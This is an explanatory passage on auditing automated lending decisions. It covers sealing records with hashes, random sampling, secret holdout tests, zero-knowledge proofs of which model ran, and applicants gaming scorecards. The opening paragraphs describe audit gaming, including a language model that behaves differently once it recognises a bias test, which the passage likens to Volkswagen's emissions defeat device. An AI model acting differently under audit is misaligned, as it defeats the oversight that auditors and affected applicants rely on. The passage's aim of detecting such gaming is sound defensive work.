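A repair may cover only the changes that the auditor tested. If an audit uses 20 surnames, the lender may correct the treatment of only those 20. Engineers can do this without intending to game the audit, because they fix the examples they are shown.

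Finally, the system may answer auditors differently from applicants. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model could behave differently in an audit even if nobody designed it to, since the models that Vohra and Ravikiran studied could usually recognise an obvious test for bias.

Researchers have shown that firms can manipulate both the explanations of a model's decisions and the results of audits, so auditors need checks that don't depend on the firm's honesty.

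### Sealing the records

A lender can seal each record when it makes the decision. It calculates the record's hash, a short code that changes if the contents change, and gives it to someone else, such as a supervisor. If each new hash also covers the previous one, any change to the earlier records or their order would change the latest hash.

Real hashes take too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version:

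1. Write the applicant's credit score and debt-to-income percentage as one number.
2. Add the previous applicant's seal, if there is one.
3. Multiply by 37 and keep the last four digits.

For the woman in district A, joining 655 and 41 gives 65541. Multiplying by 37 gives 2,425,017, so her seal is 5017. The next applicant's number is 69035. Adding 5017 and multiplying by 37 gives 2,739,924, so the second seal is 9924.

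| Applicant | Sealed correctly | First record altered later | First record left out before sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in district A (655, 41%) | 5017 | 5202 | None |
| Second applicant (690, 35%) | 9924 | 6769 | 4295 |
| Third applicant (630, 34%) | 9446 | 2711 | 1173 |

Suppose the lender lodges the final seal, 9446, and a year later changes the woman's debt-to-income percentage in its archive to 46%. The change would hide the effect of the district penalty, because with debts that high she would be refused at any address. But when the auditor recalculates the seals from the archive, the last one is 2711 instead of 9446, so somebody must have altered a record.

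If the lender leaves out the woman's record before sealing, it lodges 1173. The auditor recalculates the seals from the two remaining records, also gets 1173, and sees nothing wrong.

With the toy version, a cheater could find another record with the same seal in a few minutes of trial and error. SHA-256, a widely used real hash, produces a 64-character code, and no practical way to find a second matching record is publicly known. The lender should also add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who knew most of an applicant's details could guess the rest and check the guess against the seal.

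Sealing proves that a record hasn't changed since the lender sealed it, but not that the record was accurate or that the archive is complete. To help expose omissions, the lender can print each applicant's seal on the decision notice, so that applicants can check that their record is in the archive. If the lender left out 70 people and each had a 5% chance of checking, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%. The auditor can also compare the archive with credit bureaus' logs of the lender's enquiries.

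The auditor's plan also needs to be sealed. If both sides lodge a hash of the no-effect, directional and policy lists before the first run, neither can change the definition of similarity afterwards without being detected. The hash is evidence of when they wrote the lists, but the lists could still be poorly chosen.

### Choosing the cases at random

The auditor should choose which records to replay, and only after the lender has sealed them. If the auditor selects them using a public source of randomness, such as a lottery result announced after the sealing, everyone can verify that neither side influenced the choice.

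Suppose the lender has tampered with 2% of 10,000 records before handing them over. The chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one of them is about:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The seals would then expose the alteration. Random selection is much less likely to catch rare problems. If the lender had altered only five of the 10,000 records, the same sample would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. Random selection also can't pick a record that was never on the list.

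### Keeping some changes secret

The auditor can check whether a repair is general by holding back part of the test. Suppose the auditor has 200 surnames from the group that scored badly, tests 100 of them and gives the lender the results. After the lender says it has fixed the problem, the auditor tests all 200. If the average penalty has fallen from 5 points to zero for the first 100 names but is still 5 for the others, the repair covers only the names the lender knew about.

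A good result on the second set is evidence that the repair extends to similar surnames, but not that it extends to facts neither set included, such as first names or schools. If the replay runs on the lender's own computers, the lender can see the changed files as they arrive, so the auditor can use each secret set only once.

### Comparing the replay with the decisions people received

Volkswagen's cheating began to come to light when researchers from West Virginia University measured exhaust from cars on the road and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. In lending, the decision each applicant actually received is the equivalent of the road test. The auditor replays unchanged records and compares the outcomes with the notices applicants received, not just with the lender's copies.

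If a repeatable system reproduces all 500 decisions in a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would reproduce at least 99.4% of the lender's decisions. If the system is a language model whose outputs vary between runs, the auditor can only check whether mismatches are more common than that variation would explain. The auditor should also compare scores where they are available.

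This check covers only unaltered records, because no real decisions exist for altered ones. A system could therefore reproduce the real decisions faithfully and still treat altered records more fairly than it treats applicants.

### Proving which model gave the answer

Cryptography can close much of that gap. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed that organisations use it to prove that they apply the same rule to everyone, without publishing the rule. For a lender, the procedure would be:

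1. Before using a model, the lender lodges a sealed commitment to it, which works much like the seal on a record.
2. For each decision, the lender produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement is that the committed model, given this applicant's file, produces this result.
3. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment.
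4. In the audit, the lender must supply the same kind of proof for every changed case.

If all the proofs are valid, the audited model is the same one the lender used on the real applications. The lender can't switch to a fairer model for the audit, and the auditor never sees the formula. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind and ran several tests with it, including counterfactual audits. They tested it on models for recommending items or classifying images, which were much smaller than today's language models.

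Proving a model's calculation takes much more computation as the model gets larger. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. That is too slow for an instant decision, but a US lender has 30 days to notify an applicant and could prove a random sample of decisions afterwards.

A valid proof doesn't show that the model is fair, that its inputs were true, or that staff followed its recommendation. The scorecard, for example, would pass every check despite its district penalty. If another program screens applicants before they reach the model, the commitment has to cover that program too.

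### Using what the auditor already knows

The last defence suits an auditor who can send questions to a system but cannot inspect it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that changing a system's answers to make it look fair usually makes some of them less accurate. An auditor who privately knows the right answers can notice the drop in accuracy.

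Suppose an auditor has files on 1,000 past borrowers from another source and knows who repaid. An unaltered model for this kind of loan should predict at least 880 correctly, and the lender's gets 900 right. If the lender has to change 60 answers to hide a gap between groups, making 45 correct answers wrong and 15 wrong answers correct, the total falls to 870 and the auditor becomes suspicious. If a smaller gap takes only 20 changes, making 15 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers correct, the total is 890 and the lender passes.

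The method therefore limits how much unfairness a lender can hide, but some can still go undetected. The limit depends on how precisely the auditor knows what an honest model would achieve. That knowledge also has to be private, because Bourrée and colleagues show that an auditor who relies on a public dataset is easy to fool when the lender can consult the same data. A low score doesn't prove deception, since the lender may just have a poor model.

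### When applicants game the rule

Applicants can also change what the system sees, though each has far less power than the lender and usually wants only their own loan. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) described the problem as a game in *Strategic Classification*. The lender first publishes its rule. Each applicant then decides whether to alter their file, given the cost:

Applicant's choice = the file x′ that maximises (value of approval if x′ is approved) − cost of changing x to x′

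The lender wants its decisions on the altered files to match what the applicants' original files merited, so it must anticipate how applicants will respond to its rule when choosing it.

Suppose approval on the example scorecard is worth $500 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $50 to obtain in a way that doesn't affect repayment. It is then worth paying for up to 10 points, so everyone who starts with at least zero can reach the cut-off of 10. If the lender raises the cut-off to 20, only those who start with at least 10 will find it worth paying. The lender then approves the same people it would have approved at the original cut-off if nobody had gamed the score.

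Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal rules when the cost of changing a file is the difference between one number assigned to the new version and another assigned to the old one. For general costs, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

Raising the cut-off shifts the burden onto honest applicants. An applicant with 12.5 points qualified for a loan under the old cut-off, but must now spend $375 on 7.5 meaningless points. If each point cost her $100, because she has less time or worse advice, she would have to spend $750 and wouldn't bother, so the lender would refuse a qualified applicant. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) showed that when a lender improves accuracy this way, it places a greater burden on qualified people, and that this burden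 can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group.

### Improving, or only appearing to

Changes that improve an applicant's file often make her a better borrower too, although the original model assumes they never do. Suppose two applicants each cut their recorded debt payments by $110 a month. One has paid off a loan. The other has had her brother take over a loan on paper, but she still sends him the money. Their files are identical, so a replay would give both the same result, but only the first is in a better position to repay.

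A lender would like a rule that rewards the first but not the second. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) examines when this is possible. The answer depends on whether the lender can observe something that is easier to change through honest effort than through gaming. Bank statements might help because they would show the payments to the brother.

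In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), Miller, Milli and Hardt argue that designing a rule to encourage real improvement requires knowing which facts cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. A lender can't learn this just by checking how well its scores predict default. For example, people who stay in a job for two years may repay more often because they are cautious. In that case, if the score gives points for tenure, someone who turns down a better-paid job to earn them would raise their score but become a worse risk.

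### Disclosure and accuracy

Lenders often argue that publishing their rules would help people game them and make the scores less accurate. This concern is reasonable, especially for facts that are easy to change and have little effect on repayment. But secrecy can harm lenders as well as applicants. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who have to guess a hidden rule. Some qualified people guess wrongly and don't make a change the lender expected, so the lender can make more mistakes than it would with a published rule.

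A lender can also choose a rule that still works after it is disclosed. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which a smartphone app offered people money if a rule based on their phone use classified them in a certain way. When people knew how the rules worked, those that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake performed better than ordinary ones. The participants weren't applying for loans, but lenders in Kenya do use phone data to score borrowers.

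A US lender can't keep everything secret, because Regulation B requires it to give reasons, but it can choose how much detail to add. Telling the woman in district A that she needs $110 less in monthly debt payments encourages a change that probably makes her a safer borrower. Publishing the exact value of every item on the scorecard would help her less and make files easier to fake.

The risk that applicants will game the formula is a poor reason to keep auditors out. An auditor can examine the formula under a duty of confidentiality, or verify proofs about it without seeing it. Much of what an audit finds is also safe to publish. For example, applicants could not exploit a finding that surnames have no effect on the score.
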